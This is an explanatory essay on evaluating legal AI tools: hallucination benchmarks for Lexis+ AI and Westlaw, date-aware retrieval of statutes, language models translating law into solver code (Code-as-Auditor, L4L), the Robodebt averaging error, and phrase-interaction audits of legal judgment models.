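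Suppose the landlord in the deposit case missed the 30-day deadline and returned the money. Can the landlord still sue the tenant for the stained carpet? An appeals court in this invented state said no in *Cole v. Dunn* (2008). The state's supreme court overruled that decision in *Ames v. Birch* (2019), so the answer is now yes. A third case, *Ellis v. Ford*, is about rent increases.

| Answer | Case cited | Is the answer true? | Does the case say so? | Label |
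|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Ames v. Birch* | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Yes | *Ellis v. Ford* | Yes | No | Hallucinated (misgrounded) |
| No | *Cole v. Dunn* | No | Yes, but it is no longer good law | Hallucinated (incorrect) |
| No | *Ellis v. Ford* | No | No | Hallucinated (incorrect) |

All three cases exist, so a vendor that counts only invented cases as hallucinations could call all four answers hallucination-free.

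A lawyer who relied on the second answer would advise the client correctly. But if the lawyer copies it into a brief, the other side will point out that *Ellis* has nothing to do with carpets. The answer is also poor evidence that the tool will get the next question right, since its "yes" didn't come from the law in *Ellis*.

The mistake in the third answer is harder to catch. *Cole v. Dunn* contains exactly what the tool reported, so the lawyer has to look up the case's later history to discover the problem. Computer scientists would usually call this answer grounded, because it matches the document the model received. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a stricter, legal sense that requires the source to be governing law. They found a real example in Lexis+ AI, which described a California decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

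### What the 2024 test found

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. With one exception, they hadn't yet tried any of them on the tools, so they couldn't pick questions that they knew would cause failures. The questions were of four types:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagreed or a higher court had overruled a case.
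- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

The researchers entered the questions into Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without a search engine. Using written criteria, three people scored the answers by hand, and a fourth rescored 48 of them without seeing the first labels. The fourth person's labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time.

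| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

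Westlaw's rate partly reflects the scoring, because a single false statement makes a whole answer incorrect and Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. But many of its errors were serious. One answer stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. Another stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

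The list of retrieved documents helped the team work out where errors came from, much as the tissue map did at Moorfields. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. This suggests that LexisNexis most needed to improve retrieval, while Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but reasoned about them incorrectly.

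These diagnoses are tentative because the team couldn't see the prompts. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court, the model might have failed to use the important part of the text, or that part might not have been in the prompt.

The questions were also deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The results still refute the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations.

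### Newer tests

The percentages describe products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study doesn't cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. Newer products still make mistakes. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

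Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that survey the laws of all 50 states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with an answer key that government lawyers had compiled. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the context, which may have lowered the tool's score.

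STARA, a research system that some members of the team had helped develop, scored 83%. It splits statutes along their own structure and attaches definitions, cross-references and governing provisions to each passage, which should prevent errors like the one with Article 150. When the team checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that many were omissions in the answer key. For example, the key listed ten states with self-employment programmes for unemployed people, and STARA found nine of those and five more. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%.

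That figure isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the team concentrated its corrections on STARA's apparent errors. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but can't lower it. Still, about half of those apparent errors were the government lawyers' mistakes, so measuring correctness by agreement with experts can seriously underrate a good system.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

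Vals AI scored accuracy separately from the quality of the cited sources, which is close to the distinction between correctness and groundedness. The legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate when they gave an answer, at about 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. A specialised product may therefore offer little to a lawyer who wants only the answer, but more to one who has to cite authority to a judge.

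Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the benchmark, and that a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI allows vendors to withdraw, so its published results may be better than those of the market as a whole.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives the strongest current models a stricter test. The models work as agents that can run many searches and read documents before they answer. Lawyers wrote a list of required elements for each question, about nine on average, and an answer passes only if another language model finds every element in it. As of 5 November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8% of the questions.

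This result is less bad than it sounds, because a model that got each of nine elements right 94% of the time, independently, would pass only about 57% of the questions (0.94^9). Vals AI defends requiring every element to be right because a legal answer with one missing element can seem sound, which can make it more dangerous than an obviously wrong answer.

AI can also check citations, though not yet well enough to replace a person. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false.

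It is hard to tell from these tests how fast the tools are improving. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. A drop from 33% hallucinated answers in one study to 20% inaccurate answers in another could be due entirely to easier questions.

### Which passage influenced the answer, and which act made the law

Vendors now promise more than links, and Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* advertises "clear citations and auditable steps". De Martim argues that even if a tool went further and faithfully showed which passage had produced each sentence, it would still give the wrong kind of explanation for legal purposes, because it would only describe how the system reached its output. A lawyer also needs to know which official act created the rule, which acts changed it, and whether it was in force on the relevant date.

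An amended statute shows the difference. Suppose a 2015 act set the deposit deadline at 30 days, and an amending act published on 10 February shortens it to 21 days for tenancies that end on or after 1 April. A tenant moves out on 1 March and gets the landlord's list 25 days later. In May, the tenant's lawyer asks a RAG tool whether the list was late. The search engine retrieves the current text of section 12, and the model answers that it was late because the deadline is 21 days.

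The system's answer of 21 days is wrong, because the deadline for this tenancy was 30 days. The explanation of how the system reached that answer could still be perfect. The link works, and section 12 does say 21 days. If a tester replaced "21 days" with "30 days" in the retrieved passage, the answer would change, so the passage did influence it.

de Martim proposes that legal search should take the date as an input. In the paper's notation, statesAt(*r*, *T*, *c*) gives the versions of a provision *r* that were valid at time *T* in legal context *c*, such as a particular jurisdiction. For a tenancy that ended on 1 March, it would return "30 days", and for one that ended on 1 May, "21 days". The similarity formula has no *T*. The two versions of section 12 differ in a single number, so their vectors are almost identical, and nothing in the score favours the right one.

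The database also has to distinguish the date an act entered the official record from the date it takes effect. If it stored only 10 February, it would return the new deadline for the 1 March tenancy and make the same mistake.

The tool should return the text and the chain of acts behind it. For the tenant's deadline, that chain is the 2015 act, which set the deadline at 30 days, and the amending act, which doesn't apply to tenancies that ended in March. The lawyer can look up both acts and show them to a judge.

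A correct chain doesn't show how the system reached its answer either. The model might have answered "not late" from memory and added the chain afterwards as a justification.

de Martim's own example is the question of whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added housing to Article 6 in 2000. A tool that searches only the current text will find housing in the list and may well answer yes.

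Sometimes the law changes while the text stays the same. The presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has had the same wording since 1988. Yet court decisions in 1991, 2009, 2016 and 2019 went back and forth on whether a convicted person could be imprisoned before the last appeal. A database that stored every version of the text would still miss these changes, so it has to record binding decisions as well.

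### How far the argument goes

The distinction between the two paths seems right, and other researchers have proposed similar standards. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough, and that evaluators should also check whether the authority supports the claim for that jurisdiction, date and court, and consider authorities that the answer left out. In the deposit example, an evaluator using this standard would catch the missing rule about tenancies that end before April.

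de Martim's further claim is that ordinary RAG can't be fixed with better vectors or more retrieval stages. The paper supports this with theory and examples and reports no measurements. The results from Legal Research Bench point partly the other way. On questions that turn on whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed, the models passed 27.3% of the time, close to their overall rate of 28.4%. Questions that required them to reconcile several authorities were much harder, at 20.7%. An agent that can search again may notice an amendment and go looking for its effective date, which a single similarity search can't do.

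But de Martim wants a guarantee for this step, and a model that often finds the right version doesn't offer one. A database of dated versions could, wherever the official record is clear, but it would be expensive to build and wouldn't settle every case. A new law sometimes displaces an old one without mentioning it, and de Martim says the tool should then flag the question for a lawyer instead of guessing. The database also couldn't apply the rule to the tenant's facts unless someone encoded the statute's content as well as its dates.

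A log of "auditable steps" might record that the tool opened and read section 12. If the tool also shows the dates and the amending act, the tenant's lawyer can check them against the official journal and discover that the 21-day deadline took effect too late to apply to this tenancy. The lawyer does not need to know anything about the model to do this.

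## Statutes turned into code and run by a solver

Once the tenant's lawyer knows which deadline was in force, a few lines of code in the deposit pipeline apply it to the tenant's dates. A programmer could write those lines in minutes. Writing the rules for a whole privacy law or tax code would take far longer, so researchers now use language models to translate the statute into formal rules and the case file into formal facts. An ordinary program then derives the result.

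That program is often a solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. Suppose it receives "the tenant moved out on day 0", "the landlord sent the list on day 44", "a list sent after day 30 is late" and "this list is not late". It reports that the four statements conflict, which proves that if the first three are true, the list was late. Many solvers can also identify the statements that caused a conflict, so a lawyer can see which rule and facts decided the case.

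Researchers began to express legal rules in logic in the 1950s, and a later project encoded part of the British Nationality Act (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, *XAI-LAW*, 2026). People wrote those rules by hand, but a language model can draft hundreds in an afternoon.

When a model translates a statute into code and a solver runs it, the solver's derivation is interpretable because a trained reader can follow every rule. The derivation is also an explanation, since its steps are the reasons for the result. The translation is not interpretable, because nobody can follow how the model got from the words of the statute to the code, even though the code itself is readable. It is also unexplained, since the code doesn't include a reason for reading the statute that way.

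### Code-as-Auditor

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *Code-as-Auditor* that decides whether an organisation has broken a regulation, mainly in privacy law. In the first stage, which happens once per law, GPT-5 turns each provision into a small piece of Python code with three parts:

- The applicable condition determines whether the provision covers the case at all.
- The compliance condition determines whether the organisation did what the provision requires.
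- The effect changes how other provisions apply. An exception, for instance, can switch off the duty to obtain consent.

GPT-5 also writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions whose answers the code needs.

The second stage adapts the checklist to a particular case. A language model splits each question into four: who had to act, what they had to do, when, and where. Kim and colleagues took this division from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers the questions from a description of the case. A program runs the code for each provision and reports a violation if the provision applies and its compliance condition fails.

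One of the paper's examples shows why the split is useful. A South Korean agency outsourced 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. Korean law requires that people be able to look up such arrangements at any time. When a language model judged the case directly, it found no violation, noting that the agency had published the details. Code-as-Auditor had a separate question on whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020. The answer was no, so the program reported a violation.

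### When the file is silent

The answer to each question is True if the file supports the condition, False if the file contradicts it, and None if the file contains nothing about it. If a condition remains unproven, Code-as-Auditor doesn't find a violation, because the accuser bears the burden of proof.

This is easy to get wrong in code because Python evaluates "not None" as true. A line such as "if not list_sent, return the deposit in full" would therefore treat missing information about the list as proof that the landlord didn't send it. The generated code has to handle None explicitly.

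The burden of proof is also a legal rule, and it doesn't always fall on the same party. If the deposit statute required landlords to prove that they had sent the list, a file with no evidence either way should count in the tenant's favour. Code-as-Auditor's convention would then produce the wrong result.

None can also mean either that the file contains nothing about a list or that the small model missed the email that mentions the envelope. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish the two. They suggest that a reviewer use the unanswered questions as a checklist, which would help in either case.

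### The self-checking loop

After GPT-5 has written the code for a provision, a verifier, which is also a language model, scores it from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria:

- whether every new checklist question is necessary
- whether each question is concrete enough for a yes or no
- whether the code respects the hierarchy of articles and paragraphs
- whether its logic reflects the provision, including exceptions and missing answers
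- whether the code is valid Python.

The generator revises the code using the comments, for up to ten rounds by default, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

Without this loop, the code contained syntax errors and the system scored zero on every law. But Kim and colleagues write that the loop establishes only that a provision has become a well-formed decision procedure, not that the code preserves the statute's meaning. The fourth criterion concerns meaning, but the evidence for it is another model's assessment.

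The paper's results show how far that opinion can mislead. Performance peaked at around ten rounds, and after 14 it was 12.7 points lower on the GDPR and 16.3 points lower on the Korean law. The system keeps the version that the verifier scores highest, so extra rounds can't lower the winning score, which held steady or rose while the code became worse at its task.

### How often Code-as-Auditor was right

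The main benchmark consists of 406 published decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator. GPT-5 summarized each one, and the researchers checked the summaries against the originals. An answer counts as correct if it names an article that the regulator found violated. For the AI Act and the GDPR, the researchers used existing collections of court cases, privacy policies and invented examples.

The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed violations and false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B judged the cases in every column.

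| Law | Model alone | Best rival method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| GDPR | 43.5% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Korean privacy law | 29.4% | 43.0% | 55.3% |

On the Korean decisions, Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations. Together with the F1 score, this implies that only about 42% of the violations it reported were genuine. An agency could use such a system to select cases for a lawyer to review, but not to issue fines. Real case files would probably be harder, because summaries of finished cases tend to omit irrelevant details and emphasize the facts that mattered.

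On questions about US tax law, the code raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.3% to 82.7%. GPT-5 Mini, the best of the large models that Kim and colleagues tested without code, got 81.3%. That 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and current models are stronger than GPT-5 Mini. The result is therefore good evidence that code can substitute for a larger model, but weak evidence that a small model with code is more accurate than a large one without it.

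### What two other systems check

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4L, a system that applies Chinese criminal law. One language model extracts the facts as a prosecutor would, and another extracts them as a defence lawyer would. A solver then determines which articles and clauses fit those facts. A further model writes the verdict and chooses a sentence within the range the solver allows.

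L4L tests the encoded articles on past court cases and revises the code if the solver's results differ too much from the courts' decisions. This is a better check than a second model's opinion because the decisions come from outside the system. The test can reveal a mistake only if the sample includes a case whose result the mistake changes.

The solver also can't check whether the facts it receives match the case. In the paper's worked example, a man hands over 10 grams of the drug MDMA, but the prosecutor and defence models both report 6 grams, so using two opposed models doesn't catch the error. The solver correctly determines that 6 grams is below the 20-gram threshold for a heavier sentence. Since 10 is also below 20, the error changes nothing here, but the same error with 22 grams could put the defendant in the wrong sentencing band.

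On one large set of Chinese cases, L4L identified the specific articles with an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5.2 alone. The sentences it predicted were off by 8.3 months, compared with 8.8 for GPT-5.2. Removing the solver stage reduced the F1 score to 61.0%, far below GPT-5.2 alone, so much of the solver's contribution is to recover accuracy lost in the stages around it.

*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) applies this approach to contracts instead of statutes. Sójka and Kowalczyk work at a company that sells such a system. A language model compiles each contract once into a graph of conditions and formulas. For every later shipment or invoice, a small model selects the relevant clause and passes on the facts, and a program calculates the result.

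The system was right 99.5% of the time on 400 synthetic events under four real contracts, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2, which read the whole contract for each event. The gap was largest on a transport agreement with 76 possible branches and price brackets, where the system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%. When language models read the contracts directly, most of their errors came from using the wrong variable, such as the rate for a different weight class. They almost never made arithmetic mistakes.

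The compiler also checks the structure of a contract and warns about gaps. For example, the transport agreement sets a fuel surcharge of 1% when diesel costs between $2.00 and $2.099, and the next bracket presumably starts at $2.10, so a price of $2.0995 would fall between them. But the compiler would not catch the error if the model had written 2% where the contract has 1%. Every invoice in that bracket would then be wrong until somebody noticed, whereas a model that rereads the contract each time might make the mistake only occasionally. Sójka and Kowalczyk therefore require a legal engineer to review every translation before use.

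| System | How it checks the translation | What counts as correct in its test |
|---|---|---|
| Code-as-Auditor | A language model scores the code on five criteria | The regulator found the same article violated |
| L4L | The solver's results must be close to past outcomes | The court applied the same articles and a similar sentence |
| Sójka and Kowalczyk | Structural checks, generated test cases and human review | A second program, based on lawyers' reading of the contract, gives the same answer |

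### One sentence, two programs

Even a careful reviewer may find more than one good translation of a provision. Suppose the deposit statute says, "The landlord shall send the tenant an itemised list of deductions within 30 days." The tenant moved out on 1 March. The landlord posted the list on 28 March, and it arrived on 2 April.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| The list is late if | posted − moved out > 30 | arrived − moved out > 30 |
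| Calculation | 27 days | 32 days |
| Result | The landlord can make the deductions | The landlord must return the whole deposit |

Program A follows the ordinary meaning of "send". Program B follows the rule's purpose, which is to let tenants know within a month what the landlord is deducting. It also matches the common legal principle that a notice takes effect when it arrives. Both programs are valid and easy to read, and each gives a faithful explanation of its own result. A solver can't choose between them because it only applies the rule it is given.

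The same problem appears in Sójka and Kowalczyk's transport agreement. One clause fixes the method for calculating the fuel surcharge on the day the carrier issues the bill of lading (the receipt for the goods). Another applies the surcharge in effect on the date of service. If the price of diesel moves into a new bracket between the two dates, what the customer pays depends on how the translator reconciled the clauses. The compiled contract will treat every shipment alike, which is valuable but doesn't show that the reading is right. The 99.5% measures agreement with the reading that the company's lawyers and experts provided.

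A solver can find the cases on which two programs differ, but it can't choose between the programs. For programs A and B, it would return lists posted by day 30 that arrive after that day. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law. They matched the conditions that meant the same thing and used a solver to list the combinations of facts on which any two encodings disagreed. Another model turned a selection of these combinations into short scenarios for a lawyer to judge.

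Encodings with nearly the same structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits an AI system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race for law enforcement. Vernie and Grabmair note that the legal commentary is divided too. A team that used only one model would have received one side of this controversy as working code, with no sign that another side existed.

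### Looking for mistranslations

Many translations of statutes into code are wrong, and running the code often doesn't reveal the errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to have a language model encode short rules. Three of the programs ran, looked plausible and were accepted as correct, but were wrong. One, for a rule about a satellite and the International Space Station, calculated distance along Earth's surface and ignored altitude. Only test cases chosen to expose such errors revealed them.

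Dovier and colleagues encoded parts of the Italian criminal code by hand, partly because language models missed legal nuances. Italian law distinguishes bag-snatching from robbery partly by how closely the bag adhered to the victim's body. When they asked ChatGPT to encode "tight adherence", it produced a tidy rule about a different question, whether the thief had gained control of the object.

Their own solution to vague terms is to encode several readings at once. The program derives a result for each possible level of adherence of the bag, so the judge sees the outcome under every reading. If new evidence, such as a photograph, shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, the lawyers add that fact and the program drops the readings that require close contact. This keeps the disagreement visible, though the number of results grows quickly in a case with several vague terms.

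*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents an automatic test of whether a rule keeps its meaning when translated into logic. A language model translates the rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning.

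The team tried this on 227 rules from the Texas transport and wildlife codes. They compared each original rule with its English retranslation, using a separate model that estimates whether one text implies the other. Rules that failed the solver's check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check therefore does detect drift, but passing is weaker evidence than failing. If the first translation turns "send" into "the tenant must receive", the English version will repeat "receive", as will the second translation, and the solver will find the two misreadings equivalent.

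### A proof too long to read

A formal check can settle whether a mathematical result is correct even if nobody has read the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and would take about 590 days to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

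Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck their work by hand. To rely on the result, a person needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

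The statement is short. The zeta function, ζ, assigns a complex number ζ(s) to each complex number s other than 1. The hypothesis is that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians have agreed on this statement for generations. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version written for Lean's library. People could check that version against the textbook one once, and every later proof of the statement would benefit.

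Lean's check is of little use if the statement is wrong. For example, adding a condition that no number can meet would make the statement trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. One of the faulty Wolfram programs had the same kind of defect, as its check returned true because there was nothing to test.

Translation is a weak point in mathematics too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements from English into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one system's translations as well formed, but only 57.7% kept the original meaning, so about a third of the accepted translations were wrong. *Law And Order* (2026), which translates tax law into code, warns that legal programs can have the same problem.

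This is harder in law because lawyers often disagree about what a provision means, and courts may not settle the question until a dispute arises. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a legal conclusion also depends on facts that somebody has to find in emails and testimony. In the deposit case, a language model would supply both the encoded rule and the dates.

### Checking the reason an agency gives

Solvers can also check the justification for a decision that someone else has already made. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model encodes the eligibility rules and the reason in the agency's letter, and a solver checks whether that reason can support the decision under those rules. If the check fails, the stated reason doesn't justify the decision, but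 the decision may still be right for another reason.

The system gave the expected answer in 97.7% of tests using 50 cases from the state's appeal records. To create bad justifications, the researchers kept each letter's reason and reversed the outcome, as in "approved because your income is too high". The test shows that the system detects outright contradictions, but few agencies would send a letter containing one. A subtler error, such as the wrong income limit, would be a better test.

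The paper's worked example happens to show why. A man's benefits ended because his monthly income was $2,678.41. The encoded case compares this with a limit of $2,082. According to the hearing record, that limit applies to people with a special eligibility status, and the ordinary limit is $1,354. The man's income exceeded both, so the translator's choice of limit made no difference to him. For someone with an income of $1,800, the solver would approve a refusal under the $1,354 limit and object to it under the $2,082 limit.

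### Robodebt: a readable rule that misstated the law

People can misstate the law in code even when no language model is involved. From 2015, the Australian government compared welfare records with annual income data from the tax office to find overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave only totals for longer periods. Where people didn't supply payslips or other details, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

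Suppose a woman earns A$10,400 in eight fortnights of work, or A$1,300 in each. She spends the other 18 fortnights of the year unemployed, with no income, and correctly receives the full benefit. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights:

A$10,400 / 26 = A$400 per fortnight

In a simplified version of the rules, she can earn A$100 per fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The formula puts her income A$300 above that limit in each of the 18 fortnights, so it reduces her benefit by A$150 each time. The government demands the total of A$2,700 from her, although she owes nothing.

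Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can follow this rule. The government could have given her a faithful explanation of every step of the calculation, and the debt would still have been false. The formula gives the lawful result for someone who really earned A$400 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found nothing wrong. The CalFresh solver might also have missed the error, because if it received "A$400 in each fortnight" as a fact, it would confirm that the reduction follows from the benefit rules.

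In Code-as-Auditor's terms, the woman's income in each fortnight was None, because the tax data didn't contain fortnightly income. The formula replaced None with A$400, and she then had to prove that figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that it had no valid basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court made orders to that effect. Her averaged income was not enough evidence for a decision-maker to conclude that she owed the money. When the court approved a settlement for other recipients in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". According to that judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

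The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in its *Report* (2023) that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that lawyers inside the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet didn't mention averaging or the need to change the law.

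## Legal judgment models that reach the right verdict on the wrong facts

Unlike the Robodebt formula, which anyone could read and compare with the statute, a legal judgment model has no readable formula. It takes a description of a case and, in a single step, names the charge or predicts what a court will decide. Researchers usually test these models by comparing their answers with real court decisions. A model can do well on that test either by applying the law to what the defendant did or by reacting to words like "knife", and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy.

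Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, developed a way to examine what a correct answer is based on. In one of their cases, condensed from a Chinese data set, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. The researchers asked two legal language models what crime Andy had committed. SaulLM-7B, trained on English-language legal texts, answered "Assault", and BAI-Law-13B, trained on Chinese ones, answered "Intentional Injury". Both answers are right under the laws of the countries concerned, but each model's score for its answer depended heavily on what Bob did.

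### Masking every combination of phrases

Two senior lawyers first choose ten informative phrases in a case. The researchers then run the model on every version of the text in which some of these phrases are masked, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. For each version they record a score for the verdict:

v = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the model gives the verdict as its next word. (If the verdict consists of several word fragments, the researchers add up their scores.)

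Next, they describe all 1,024 scores with an AND-OR model, which is a baseline plus a list of effects. An AND effect applies when all of its phrases are visible, and an OR effect applies when at least one of its phrases is visible.

Suppose the housing charity's model gives "return in full" a score of 1.0 when both dates are masked. The score is 1.2 if only "moved out 1 March" is visible, 1.1 if only "list sent 14 April" is visible, and 3.0 if both are. The first date adds 0.2 on its own and the second adds 0.1. The AND effect of the pair is what remains:

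3.0 − 1.2 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 1.7

A Shapley value would divide the 1.7 between the two dates. The AND-OR model keeps it as one joint effect, which suits a deadline, since neither date means much without the other. For any set of phrases S, the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, |S| is the number of phrases in S, and v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible. OR effects have a mirror-image formula. Before applying the two formulas, the researchers split each score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that makes the effects as small as possible in total.

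### The reliable share

A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers, including three people with more than eight years' experience as criminal trial judges, then sorted the phrases by majority vote:

- Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the verdict. In Andy's case these are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured".
- Irrelevant phrases, such as "morning" and "had an argument", are not.
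- Forbidden phrases would mislead, usually because they describe someone else's acts. Here they are "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death".

An AND effect counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' portion counts as reliable. The reliable share is then

reliable share = Σ |reliable effects| / Σ |all effects|

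Suppose a model has four effects in Andy's case:

| Effect | Size | Reliable part |
|---|---|---|
| AND: "bit" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AND: "slightly injured" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AND: "death" | −0.5 | 0 |
| OR: "bit", "morning" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total, ignoring signs | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The reliable share is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. The formula ignores signs, so "death" counts against the model even though it makes "assault" less likely. With their signs, the four effects add up to 0.4, so the model can still reach the right verdict.

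### What the audit found

Chen and colleagues tested the two legal models and two general ones, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The English cases came from a collection on the European Court of Human Rights and a set of criminal law questions called Learned Hand Crime. The Chinese cases came from CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN. They drew 100 random cases for each task. They report that over half of these effects, which they call interactions, were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict.

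Most of the effects involved only a few phrases, and many worked against each other. In all but one combination of model and data set, more than 60% of the total effect cancelled out. In the four-effect example above, 71% cancels out, since only 0.4 of 1.4 remains.

In the axe-and-shovel case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. SaulLM's score for "assault" rose, as it should, by 0.47 because of "slightly injured" and by 0.33 because of "bit". But it also rose by 0.93 because of "with a shovel" and by 0.19 because of "injuring", and fell by 1.04 because of "death". These last three effects, all from Bob's acts, add up to only 0.08, which may be why they didn't change the verdict. If so, the verdict was correct by chance. An effect of 0.93 multiplies the odds of a one-fragment answer by about 2.5, so Bob's use of a shovel could change the charge against Andy.

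A model's reliable share is hard to judge without a baseline. A model that reacted equally to each of the ten phrases, and not to any combination of them, would have a reliable share equal to the proportion of phrases that are relevant. The last column of the table gives this proportion for three cases that both models answered correctly.

| Case | SaulLM | BAI-Law | Equal reaction to every phrase |
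|---|---|---|---|
| Andy's axe and Bob's shovel | 41.5% | 44.5% | 40% |
| A punch that left a man in a coma | 76.9% | 77.0% | 40% |
| A judge robbed at knifepoint | 81.4% | 78.9% | 30% |

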